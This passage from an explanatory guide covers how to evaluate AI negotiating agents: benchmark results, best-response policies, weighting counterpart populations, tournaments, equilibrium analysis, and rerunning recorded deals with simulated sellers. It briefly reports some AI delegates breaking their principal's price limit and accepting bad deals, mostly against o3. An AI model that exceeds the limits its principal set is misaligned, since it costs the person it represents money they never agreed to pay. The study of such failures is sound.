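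Each delegate takes part in 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each combination of regime and family. Each set of 100 has 25 negotiations for each pairing of the delegate's role with the side that opens. Matched negotiations across the regimes share their random draws. For example, an overlap negotiation and its matching no-deal negotiation have the same stance and urgency but differ in whether the two limits leave room for a deal.

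### What the models earned

Besides the 13 language models, Zhang and colleagues tested three simple rules that concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The table gives results for the rules and five of the models in negotiations where a deal was possible. The scores date from May 2026.

| Delegate | Deals closed | Share of zone when it closed | Share of zone overall |
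|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| 10% rule | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| 1% rule | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the deal rate hardly distinguishes them. Doubao closed the most deals but captured the second-smallest share of the zone. GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest model in the test, did worse than all three rules, including one that barely concedes.

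When the two sides' limits left no room for a deal, only Qwen3.6-Plus signed a bad one, once in 600 negotiations. The scripted counterpart makes this test easier to pass because it never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so a bad deal is possible only if the delegate breaks its principal's limit. The delegate itself ended between 6% and 100% of these negotiations, depending on the model. In the rest, the counterpart usually left or the rounds ran out. A delegate that relies on the counterpart or the round limit to end the negotiation would waste its principal's time with a real seller, and might be at risk of a bad deal with one who kept pushing.

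Every model earned less against the two counterpart families with informative language than against the two without it. The gap ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the bargaining zone for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and its 95% interval excluded zero for nine of the 13 models. This is odd, because a delegate can always ignore a message, so extra information should never reduce its earnings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle.

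The models' ranking also changes with the difficulty of the negotiation. Zhang and colleagues sorted the negotiations into five groups by difficulty, based on factors such as the width of the bargaining zone and the counterpart's stance. The models' shares of the zone were 27% to 58% lower in the hardest group than in the easiest. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first overall but fifth in the hardest group, where Gemini 3.1 Pro came first. GLM-5.1, second overall, fell seven places.

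Small differences in price can add up for a principal who trades often. In one extension of the benchmark, a delegate starts with $100 and buys stock for resale over 50 periods while paying running costs. Five models ended with averages of $380 to $443. Grok 4.20 ended with $110 and went bankrupt in one of its four sessions, and GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in two of four. With so few sessions, the bankruptcy rates are very rough.

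### The best policy against the program

An evaluator who knows the counterpart's formulas can work backwards from the last round to calculate the best result any delegate could get against it.

Suppose the neutral seller asks $950 in round 10, and its earlier behaviour makes limits of $800 and $900 equally likely. The owner will pay up to $1,000, so accepting earns $50. A final offer of $800 would earn $200, but only a seller with the lower limit could accept it, with a probability of 62%, so its expected value is $62.25. A final offer of $900 would earn $100. The seller accepts it with a probability of 75% if its limit is $800 and 62% if its limit is $900, so its expected value is $68.64. No other price has a higher expected value, so the best policy offers $900.

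In earlier rounds a rejected offer may bring a counter-offer, and the delegate then has another turn. The value of offering a price p is therefore:

Σ b(type) × [a × surplus(p) + (1 − a) × (1 − w) × V_next]

The sum runs over the seller's possible types, and b is the probability of each. Here a is the chance that the seller accepts, w is the chance that it otherwise walks away, and V_next is the value of playing as well as possible from the next round on. After each reply, the policy updates b by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to types likely to reply that way. Zhang and colleagues made this manageable by using a grid of about 300 types.

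The policy also sees the counterpart's tone and posture directly, while a real delegate has to infer them from the message, so the policy's score is meant as an upper bound. GLM-5.1 reached 77% of that score, Claude Opus 4.6 76% and GPT-4o-mini 22%.

### Splitting the shortfall

A delegate may fall short of the best policy because it misjudges the seller or because it chooses poorly given what it knows. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues ran the models again with more information. In one condition, the model received a summary of the correct probabilities in each round. In another, it was given the seller's actual type. They then split the shortfall into three parts:

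- *Inference* is the gain from giving the model the correct probabilities.
- *Uncertainty* is the further gain from telling it the seller's true type.
- *Control* is the best policy's score minus the score of the model that knows the true type.

The final-round example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a delegate wrongly feels certain that the seller's limit is $800, but otherwise plays perfectly:

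| Condition | Final offer | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate's own guess | $800 | $62.25 |
| Delegate with the correct probabilities | $900 | $68.64 |
| Delegate that knows the true limit | $800 or $900, whichever is the limit | $93.37 |
| Best policy | $900 | $68.64 |

The shortfall is $6.39. Inference is also $6.39, uncertainty is $24.73 and control is −$24.73. Control is negative because the best policy has to work from probabilities, while the delegate in the third row knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a negative control figure as a model beating the approximate, grid-based policy. This example shows that control can also be negative when the calculation is exact.

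Inference can also be negative. For GPT-4o-mini it was −6% of the shortfall, meaning the model earned less when given the correct probabilities. The parts measure how a model responds to extra information, and information it can't use may only distract it, so a small inference figure doesn't show that the model had judged the seller well.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
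| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini is limited by control, since it does badly even when it knows the seller's type, and that Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 are limited by uncertainty. The uncertainty label is easy to misread, because the best policy doesn't know the seller's type either, so not knowing it can't explain why a model does worse than that policy. Adding the uncertainty and control parts of the shortfall gives a fairer comparison, between a model that has the correct probabilities and a policy with much the same information. The sum is 82% of the shortfall for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and 99% for Claude Opus 4.7. These models therefore fall short mostly because they fail to turn good probabilities into good offers.

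Other results support this. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its counterparts but only a middling score. The leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate over the ten rounds, although each reply gave the models more evidence.

### Best against whom?

The computed policy is the best one against this program, with these types in these proportions, over ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues say that the policy isn't a standard for bargaining with people and that the counterpart wasn't estimated from human behaviour. They took the counterpart's features, such as the effects of deadlines and first offers, from negotiation research, but chose the numbers themselves.

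If a delegate knew the neutral seller's $800 limit and offered exactly that in every round, then under the acceptance formula the seller would agree within ten rounds 99.9% of the time and keep no surplus. Even an aggressive seller from the Adversarial family with the same urgency would agree about 96% of the time. A human seller might well refuse such an offer.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their ranking depends on the invented prices. They built a second version from the price histories of 831 Amazon products and ran 11 of the models on it. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Claude Opus 4.6 came first and GPT-4o-mini last in both. Several weaker models scored lower on the second version, including Qwen3.6-Plus, which fell from 0.604 to 0.492. The penalty for informative language shrank for all 11 models and disappeared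 for three. Zhang and colleagues infer from the similar ranking and recurring weaknesses that the weaknesses come from the models, not the artificial prices.

That inference applies only to prices, because the counterpart in the second version uses the same formulas. A model that ranks highly because it suits this program will tend to rank highly in both versions. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how the models would rank with human sellers, and finding that out requires a comparison with people.

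The new prices also make the program behave less plausibly, because its share of the surplus now barely affects whether it accepts an offer. The acceptance formula measures an offer's margin against the whole public price range, which in the product version covers an entire category of goods. The typical bargaining zone is about as wide in dollars as before, but it shrinks from 25% of that range to 1.3%. For a neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5 in round 5, moving from the worst price in the zone to the best used to raise the chance of acceptance from 48% to 80%. In the product version, the same move raises it from 48% to 50%.

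A more informative check keeps the prices and replaces the counterpart. Nguyen and colleagues did this with their freight broker in 6,750 negotiations, using language models in place of the scripted trucking firms. The broker's savings were similar, and it closed more deals. This is some evidence that its results did not depend on the scripts, but language models may be more willing to agree than the people who run trucking firms.

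## Choosing and weighting the counterpart population

A *counterpart population* is the set of simulated counterparts in an evaluation, with the share that each one has. In the machine example, 60% of sellers were patient, 30% were urgent and 10% needed $1,100, and the firm policy beat the soft one by $168 to $149.20. Now suppose that only 10% of sellers are urgent and 80% are patient, while 10% still need $1,100. Both delegates behave exactly as before, but their scores change:

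Firm: 0.8 × $100 + 0.1 × $360 + 0.1 × $0 = $116

Soft: 0.8 × $152 + 0.1 × $200 − 0.1 × $20 = $139.60

The soft policy now leads by $23.60. To find where the ranking flips, let q be the share of urgent sellers, so that the share of patient ones is 0.9 − q:

Firm: 100 × (0.9 − q) + 360q = 90 + 260q

Soft: 152 × (0.9 − q) + 200q − 2 = 134.80 + 48q

The two policies do equally well when 212q = 44.80, so the firm policy is better when more than about 21% of sellers are urgent. Each percentage point of sellers switched from patient to urgent raises the firm policy's advantage over the soft one by $2.12.

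If the evaluator recorded each counterpart's type, they can calculate the policy's average result for any mix of those types without running new negotiations. They multiply the average result for each type by that type's share of the mix and add the products.

### Where the weights come from

Records of real markets are one source for the counterpart population. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, which found that patient buyers paid less and that people bargained differently over cheap and expensive items. Such records can show how often sellers hold out or give in, but they rarely show the lowest price a seller would have taken. People selling household goods on eBay also may not behave like people selling workshop machines.

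The owner's past dealings are more like the next purchase, but there are fewer of them. Suppose the owner has dealt with 40 sellers, of whom 12 were urgent. The estimated share of urgent sellers is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 44%, which includes the break-even share of 21%. If the share stayed at 30%, the owner would need records of about 103 sellers before the interval excluded the break-even share. Running more simulated negotiations wouldn't narrow the interval, because they don't show how many sellers are urgent.

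Without records, the evaluator has to state an assumption. Bergemann and colleagues draw each seller's limit at random from between 60% and 90% of the product's lowest past price. Craigslist listings show only an asking price, so they set the lowest past price at half of it. Someone who advertised a machine at $1,000 would always have a limit between $300 and $450. Many real sellers would refuse $450, so these results are better evidence of how well a model divides a given bargaining zone than of how much money it would save.

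Weighting counterpart types equally is also an assumption. TERMS-Bench runs the same number of negotiations with each of its six counterpart families. The Candid and Taciturn families use the same pricing rules, so those rules count twice.

When the shares are uncertain, the evaluator can report the scores over a plausible range:

| Share of urgent sellers | Firm policy | Soft policy | Firm minus soft |
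|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $116.00 | $139.60 | −$23.60 |
| 20% | $142.00 | $144.40 | −$2.40 |
| 30% | $168.00 | $149.20 | +$18.80 |

If the evidence puts the share between 25% and 35%, the firm policy scores higher across the whole range, so the exact figure doesn't matter. If the share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the owner needs another way to choose. They might prefer the policy with the higher worst-case score, which is the soft one ($139.60 against $116). They might instead compare how much they could lose by choosing one policy when the other would have scored higher. That loss could reach $23.60 for the firm policy and $18.80 for the soft one, so this rule also favours the soft policy.

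The mix of negotiations matters as well as the mix of counterparts. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of valuing partial agreements in games where several parties make binding commitments one after another. None was best in every type of game. For example, one that considered only immediate payoffs suited games in which progress came in small steps.

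### Rival agents as the population

An evaluator can have a set of negotiating agents bargain with one another instead of scripting the counterparts. In a *round-robin* tournament, every agent meets every other, so each is both a policy under test and a counterpart for the rest.

The yearly negotiation competition that began in 2010 works this way. Programs with private preferences mostly bargain in pairs over several issues. The competition also has a supply-chain league, in which programs run factories in a simulated market and negotiate with one another to buy materials and sell products. A factory's profit depends on its suppliers, customers and competitors. More recently, MIT Sloan described a round-robin competition between AI agents from more than 40 countries, with over 180,000 negotiations.

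A population of rival entrants can respond to arguments as well as prices, unlike the scripted sellers in TERMS-Bench. But the mix of counterparts depends on who entered, and it may bear little resemblance to the mix a principal will meet.

### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues ran a round-robin of five language models, all from 2025. This is almost certainly the research that Yale publicised in December 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) doesn't name the paper or the models, but the university, the number of models and the number of negotiations match.

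Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, 400 with a bargaining zone and 200 without. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. Agents made offers through one command and sent messages through another, so the evaluators' software could distinguish binding offers from prices mentioned in messages.

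Bergemann and colleagues measured how often a model broke its limit, how often it closed a deal when one was possible, and what share of the bargaining zone it took in the deals it closed. As in the machine example, multiplying the last two measures gives an overall score.

| Model | Buyer: deals closed | Buyer: share when it closed | Buyer: score | Seller: deals closed | Seller: share when it closed | Seller: score |
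|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 46.3% | 95.6% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 43.4% | 91.7% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.4% | 35.1% | 33.1% | 92.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 32.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 21.0% | 94.9% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

OpenAI's o3 took the largest share in both roles and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded quickly enough to reach agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It gave up 67% of its remaining room per round, compared with 47% for o3, yet it closed the fewest deals. Conceding faster gives the soft policy in the machine example a higher deal rate, but it didn't do so for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

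These averages weight the five opponents equally, but results vary widely between them. As a buyer, o3 earned about 59% of the zone from DeepSeek sellers but 32% from copies of itself. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the better buyer, earning about 35% to o3's 33%. It would become the best buyer overall once about 65% of sellers were Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the other four kinds remained equally common. However, a two-point gap over 400 negotiations could be chance, so the 65% figure is very rough.

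The population has an even larger effect on the rate of broken limits. When no price could satisfy both sides' limits, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a price below its own limit in 23 of 1,000 negotiations. All 23 were against o3, and they made up 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 in this test. Every bad deal that the two Gemini models accepted as sellers in this test was also against o3. Without o3 in the tournament, none of these three models would have accepted a bad deal in this test.

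Stanford HAI's article on automated negotiation reports that weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit against stronger opponents, compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

### Cycles and copies

An average can also mislead when policies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, found such a circle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. The Elo system, which gives each player a single rating, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups, and no set of single ratings could have predicted all three correctly.

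Copies of an agent cause a separate problem. Suppose A almost always beats B, B almost always beats C, and C almost always beats A. The table, adapted from an example by Balduzzi and colleagues, shows how often the agent in each row wins. It lists C twice, and matches between identical agents count as 50%.

| | A | B | C | Copy of C | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99% | 1% | 1% | 38% |
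| B | 1% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 62% |
| C | 99% | 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Without the copy, all three agents would average 50%. With it, B appears best only because the agent it beats is in the population twice.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* as a remedy. They imagine a game in which two players each choose the probabilities of fielding each agent. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The method uses the equilibrium probabilities as weights and, if there are several equilibria, takes the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Here A and B get a third each, and C and its copy get a sixth each. Every agent's weighted average is then 50%, as it was without the copy.

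In a second version of the method, one player picks agents to score as highly as possible, and the other picks the hardest mix of tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari games. Several programs beat the human under a plain average, but the human tied with the best of them under the equilibrium weights. The researchers concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

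This remedy suits a tournament, where the number of copies depends on who happened to enter, but not the workshop owner, in whose market 60 of every 100 sellers really are patient. Applied to the dollar results in the machine example, the method would give all the weight to sellers who need $1,100, because a delegate can't earn anything from them. Balduzzi and colleagues first rescale the scores on each task to run from 0 to 1. After that step, patient sellers get a weight of 50% and the other two types get 25% each. The two policies tie under these weights, which still don't match the mix of sellers the owner will meet.

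*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data on others, and that it gives the evaluator no way to mark some tasks as more important. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves note that a small change in the data can shift the weights sharply, so sampling error could determine which opponents receive weight.

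There may also be no cycle to correct. In the five-model tournament, the combined results from both roles give a consistent order: o3 did better than each of the others head to head, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. An evaluator can check for cycles before replacing a plain average with a more complicated method.

### Finding an equilibrium by simulation

Principals on both sides choose their delegates, so the population a delegate meets may depend on which policies work well. *Empirical game-theoretic analysis* estimates where those choices might settle. Researchers had applied it to poker and auctions before language models began to negotiate. It has four steps:

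1. List the policies that each side might use.
2. Run every pairing many times and enter the average results in a table.
3. Find an equilibrium, which is a policy or random mix of policies for each side such that neither gains by switching alone.
4. Search for a policy outside the table that would do better against the equilibrium. If there is one, add it and repeat from step 2.

The results of Bergemann and colleagues can serve as the table. They are the approximate overall scores of the two strongest models, with the buyer's share of the bargaining zone first in each cell.

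| | Seller uses o3 | Seller uses Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses o3** | 32.1%, 67.2% | 33.1%, 65.9% |
| **Buyer uses Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 28.5%, 70.3% | 35.3%, 61.2% |

Suppose both sides start with Gemini. The seller can gain about nine points by switching to o3. If the buyer then switches too, its share of the zone rises from 28.5% to 32.1%. Neither side gains by switching back, so o3 against o3 is an equilibrium, and it remains one when the other three models are included. A buyer who relied on the tournament average would expect 46% from o3, but would get 32% if sellers also chose the strongest model.

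This equilibrium depends on a seller earning only 1.3 points more with o3 than with Gemini against an o3 buyer, a difference that could easily be sampling error. If Gemini were the better choice there, the seller would switch to Gemini, the buyer would follow, and then both would switch back to o3 in the same order. Because this cycle would repeat, the only equilibrium between these two models would be a random mix.

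Step 4 is the hardest. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's *deviation gain* as the most it could earn by changing only its own policy, minus what it earns now. At an equilibrium, every party's deviation gain is zero. But no one can check every possible policy for a language model, so a search that finds no improvement shows only that the policies it tried were no better.

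### Average strength and the worst case

A policy can do well against a fixed set of opponents and still have a weakness that an opponent could learn to exploit. Shen and colleagues therefore score policies in two ways. *Tournament strength* is a policy's average result against the other policies under test. To measure *robustness*, they freeze the policy and let a language model repeatedly rewrite the opponent's strategy to beat it. The opponent has ten rounds of four matches each, and the policy's robustness score is its result in the worst round.

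The paper compares nine ways of writing strategies for 13 games and negotiations, with the same language model carrying out every strategy. Its own method uses *fictitious play*, in which each side repeatedly looks for the best response to the average of what the other side has done so far. A language model summarises the opponent's past strategies in words, then writes a strategy in response to the summary. The table compares this method with two others on a buying-and-selling task and across all 13.

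| How the model wrote its strategy | Buying and selling: strength | Buying and selling: robustness | All tasks: strength | All tasks: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the opponent's thinking | 0.573 | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Debate | 0.552 | 0.559 | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| Fictitious play | 0.472 | 0.477 | 0.533 | 0.421 |

Across all tasks, fictitious play scored highest of the nine methods on both strength and robustness. Its lead over reasoning about the opponent was negligible in strength but larger in robustness. In buying and selling, reasoning about the opponent won the tournament and debate was the most robust.

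The robustness scores only approximate the worst case. In buying and selling, debate did slightly better in its worst round against the adapting opponent than on average in the tournament, so the adapting opponent was evidently no harder to face than the average tournament opponent. A more capable one might have found a weakness and lowered the score. The scores are also biased downward by chance, because the lowest of ten averages, each over only four matches, will partly reflect bad luck. An evaluator can reduce this bias by choosing the most damaging opponent from one set of matches and then scoring the policy against it in new ones.

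Which measure matters more depends on how much the counterpart can learn about the delegate. Someone selling a machine to the workshop once has little chance to study the delegate, so the average over likely sellers is the better guide. A dealer who meets the same delegate every week can experiment with it, so the owner needs to know how much the dealer could gain by doing so.

### When many people use the same delegate

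A policy that many buyers use gives sellers more chances to learn how it behaves. Shen and colleagues point out that once other parties infer a policy, they adjust their own policies to suit their goals. The test population may then no longer represent the sellers the policy faces.

In the machine example, urgent sellers might learn to act like patient ones. The firm policy pays urgent sellers $600 and patient sellers $800, while the soft policy pays them $800 and $840. Acting patient gets a seller a higher price but a lower chance of a deal, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the seller's own limit. These are an urgent seller's average gains, using the closing rates from the original example:

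| Urgent seller's limit | Firm policy: acts urgent | Firm policy: acts patient | Soft policy: acts urgent | Soft policy: acts patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $270 | $250 | $500 | $513 |
| $500 | $90 | $150 | $300 | $323 |

If urgent sellers have a limit of $300, acting patient benefits them against the soft policy but not against the firm one. The soft policy's score falls from $149.20 to $134.80, and the firm policy's stays at $168. If their limit is $500, acting patient benefits them against both policies. The firm policy's score falls to $90, and the soft policy becomes the better choice by almost $45. The original test can't distinguish between these two cases because its urgent sellers could not act patient.

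An evaluator can study such changes by rerunning a whole market. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents traded books for employees in six offices. The company then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in its earlier Project Deal, the model mattered more than the instructions. When a rerun changes many agents at once, each of them has both a new policy and new counterparts. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can first change only one agent, then change the rest.

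## Rerunning a delegate's own recorded case

A market-wide average may be of little help to an owner who wants to know about one purchase. Suppose the delegate has just bought the workshop's machine for $900, a surplus of $100. The owner may wonder whether another delegate, or the same one on another day, would have done better. To find out, an evaluator can rerun that purchase with the same machine, instructions and limit:

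1. Save the delegate's full configuration, from the model version to the harness.
2. Save the state at every turn, including messages, offers, tool results, the delegate's notes and the time left.
3. Choose a restart point, either the opening or a later turn.
4. Put a simulator that responds to new offers in the seller's place.
5. Run many continuations with the original delegate and with any alternatives.
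6. Compare the real deal with the spread of simulated results.

The first two steps have to happen during the real negotiation, because a chat log rarely includes the settings or the delegate's private notes. If the provider has since withdrawn the model version, the rerun tests a different policy.

An evaluator can also restart partway through to estimate a single move's effect on the owner's payoff, by running continuations from just before the move and from just after it. If continuations average $120 from just before the delegate's second offer and $90 from just after it, the offer cost the owner about $30 compared with what the delegate usually achieves from that point. In reinforcement learning, the average before the move is the *state value*, V, and the average after it is the *action value*, Q.

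If the recorded deal is much worse than most of the simulated ones, the delegate may have been unlucky, or the simulated seller may be more generous than the real one. The evaluator therefore has to check the simulator against the transcript before drawing conclusions about the delegate.

### Building a seller from one transcript

Once a delegate departs from the recording, the seller's recorded replies no longer fit, so the simulator has to work out what this seller would have said. Kim and colleagues built such simulators from recorded coding sessions. A language model reads the user's messages and lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish, and what led the user to raise or drop it. During a replay, the simulator checks each new agent turn against this list, updates which wishes are still open, and writes a reply in the user's style.

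The same method could represent a seller who wants the machine gone by Friday and offers free delivery only after hearing that the workshop is nearby. A delegate that never mentioned the workshop's location would not get the offer, even though the offer appears in the transcript.

To test whether their simulator adapted properly, Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with two kinds of agent, one instructed to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and the other instructed to avoid them. The agent that avoided them should complete more of the work with fewer corrections. It did so in 66% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With three other simulators, the figure was 51% to 56%, not reliably different from chance.

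Their simulator still differed a lot from the real user. A language-model judge rated the simulator's replies 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones when it wrote one at a time, and 45 when it wrote three in a row. In 52% of replays, the simulator asked for work that the user had never requested. A simulated seller that also added requests might demand a deposit or faster payment, which would change the value of the deal.

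A language model that makes all of the seller's decisions may also drift from its scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found with simulated users of this kind in *TurnFlow*. In their own simulator, a language model interprets the last message, fixed rules choose the reaction, and a language model words it. If two assistants' replies have the same effect on the scenario, both get the same reaction, however they are worded. In a negotiation, this would make it harder for a delegate to gain an advantage from writing style alone.

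*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) describes a check that suits a recorded case. At each turn of a real conversation, the simulator receives everything said so far and writes the customer's next reply, which the evaluator compares with the real one. Simulating whole conversations makes faulty strategies easier to see, but the simulated assistant may have caused any oddity in them. For the workshop's purchase, the evaluator can run the turn-by-turn check against the seller's actual replies. A single negotiation contains only a few of these, so passing the check is little evidence that a simulator is good, though the check can still reveal a bad one.

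### The seller's hidden limit

The transcript doesn't include the lowest price the seller would have taken. If the seller refused $800, their limit might be higher, or they might have been holding out for more. The evaluator can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each possible limit is, as the best policy in TERMS-Bench does during a negotiation.

Suppose the seller refused $800 in the second-to-last round and accepted the delegate's offer of $900 in the last round. Assume that sellers never accept less than their limit, and that they accept an offer at their limit 50% of the time, $100 above it 70% of the time, and $200 above it 90% of the time. The starting probabilities below are invented, and the percentages are rounded.

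| Seller's limit | Before the talks | After the seller refuses $800 | After the seller accepts $900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | 25% | 11% | 26% |
| $800 | 25% | 18% | 34% |
| $900 | 20% | 29% | 39% |
| $1,000 | 30% | 43% | 0% |

For each continuation, the simulator draws a limit from one of these columns, and every delegate under test gets the same draws. Using only the most probable limit would distort the result. After the deal, that limit is $900, so an evaluator would conclude that the delegate had no chance of buying for less, although there is a 61% chance that the seller's limit was $800 or lower.

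### The danger of hindsight

The evaluator also has to decide which column to use. Suppose the owner asks whether the delegate should have repeated its $800 offer in the last round instead of raising it to $900. These are the average surpluses from rerunning that round:

| Final offer | Using what the delegate knew | Using the outcome as well |
|---|---|---|
| $900 | $36.43 | $67.45 |
| $800 again | $32.86 | $71.37 |

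The ranking changes because the seller's acceptance of $900 rules out a limit of $1,000 and makes the lower limits more probable. The delegate could not have had this information when it chose its offer, and $900 was the better choice on the evidence it had. Penalising the delegate for that choice would lead the owner to prefer delegates that gamble.

The outcome does belong in the calculation if the owner wants to know how much this particular seller might have conceded. In that case, repeating $800 would have earned $71.37 on average, less than the $100 the real offer earned. Offering $900 again would also average less, at $67.45, because sellers of these types would sometimes refuse.

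Hindsight can also enter through the simulator's instructions. A language model that writes them after reading the whole transcript may include the fact that the seller settled for $900. The simulated seller may then move towards $900 whatever the delegate does, which would make every delegate look alike. The evaluator can prevent this by removing the transcript's ending before anyone writes the instructions, and by checking that the restarted delegate's notes contain nothing from later turns.

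The choice of cases can have a similar effect. An owner is most likely to request a rerun after a bad result, and bad results are partly due to bad luck. In the earlier example, the firm policy closed with half of the patient sellers and earned an average of $100 across all of them. If the owner reruns only the failures, the same policy will appear to improve from $0 to an average of $100. To measure a new delegate's improvement, the evaluator has to rerun the old one too and compare the two sets of reruns.

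### A marketplace run four times

When the counterpart was an AI agent, the evaluator can run that agent again instead of imitating it. Anthropic did this with a whole marketplace in its December 2025 Project Deal. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then traded on Slack without consulting anyone.

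Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods.

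The table shows how using Opus instead of Haiku affected the results. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models performed equally well.

| Outcome | Effect of using Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received by a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid by a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
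| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price estimates are based on the 161 items that sold at least twice over the four runs, so each item can be compared with itself. The median price was $12, so a difference of a few dollars is substantial. But the effect on one item can be very different from the average. For the broken bike, the gap between the two models was ten times the average effect for sellers, and one sale under each model isn't enough to tell how much of that gap was luck.

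The estimates also cover only completed sales. Anthropic warns that they may overstate Opus's effect on prices if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

Participants didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker model, Haiku. They saw the results of all four runs without knowing which models had produced them, and rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, the true share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%, so many people may still have noticed a difference. An ordinary principal would have a harder time noticing one, because they see only one result.

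Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. Items from aggressive sellers fetched about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for this, the difference was about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The evidence about instructions is weaker than the evidence about models. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the same person could have Opus in one run and Haiku in another. Participants chose their own instructions and kept them in all four runs, so comparing instructions means comparing different people with different belongings. To isolate the effect of instructions, an evaluator would have to rerun the same person's case and change only the instructions.

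### Rerunning the trading floor

Anthropic varied instructions as well as models when it reran Project Swap, the book-trading market it described in September 2026. Dozens of reruns of each trading floor can show how widely results vary, which Project Deal's four runs could not do.

Project Swap also tested how well the agents represented their principals. Each agent knew its principal's tastes only from a five-minute chat. The agent and its principal each ranked ten books, and their rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals.

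A rerun that keeps the original instructions also keeps any misunderstanding in them. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Rerunning that case could show whether the agent paid too much, but an evaluator who scored only the price would count buying the duplicate for less as an improvement. The evaluator can avoid this by asking the principal what each possible deal would be worth to him, without using the delegate's notes.

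### Many delegates in one market

In both projects, each agent's results depended on the other agents in its market. If an Opus agent buys a snowboard, a Haiku agent can no longer buy it. Suppose each Opus agent gains one deal and each Haiku agent loses one as a result. The gap between the two groups is then two deals, but a person who switches from an average position to Opus gains only one. The two-deal gap in Project Deal could therefore overstate what a better model would add for one participant.

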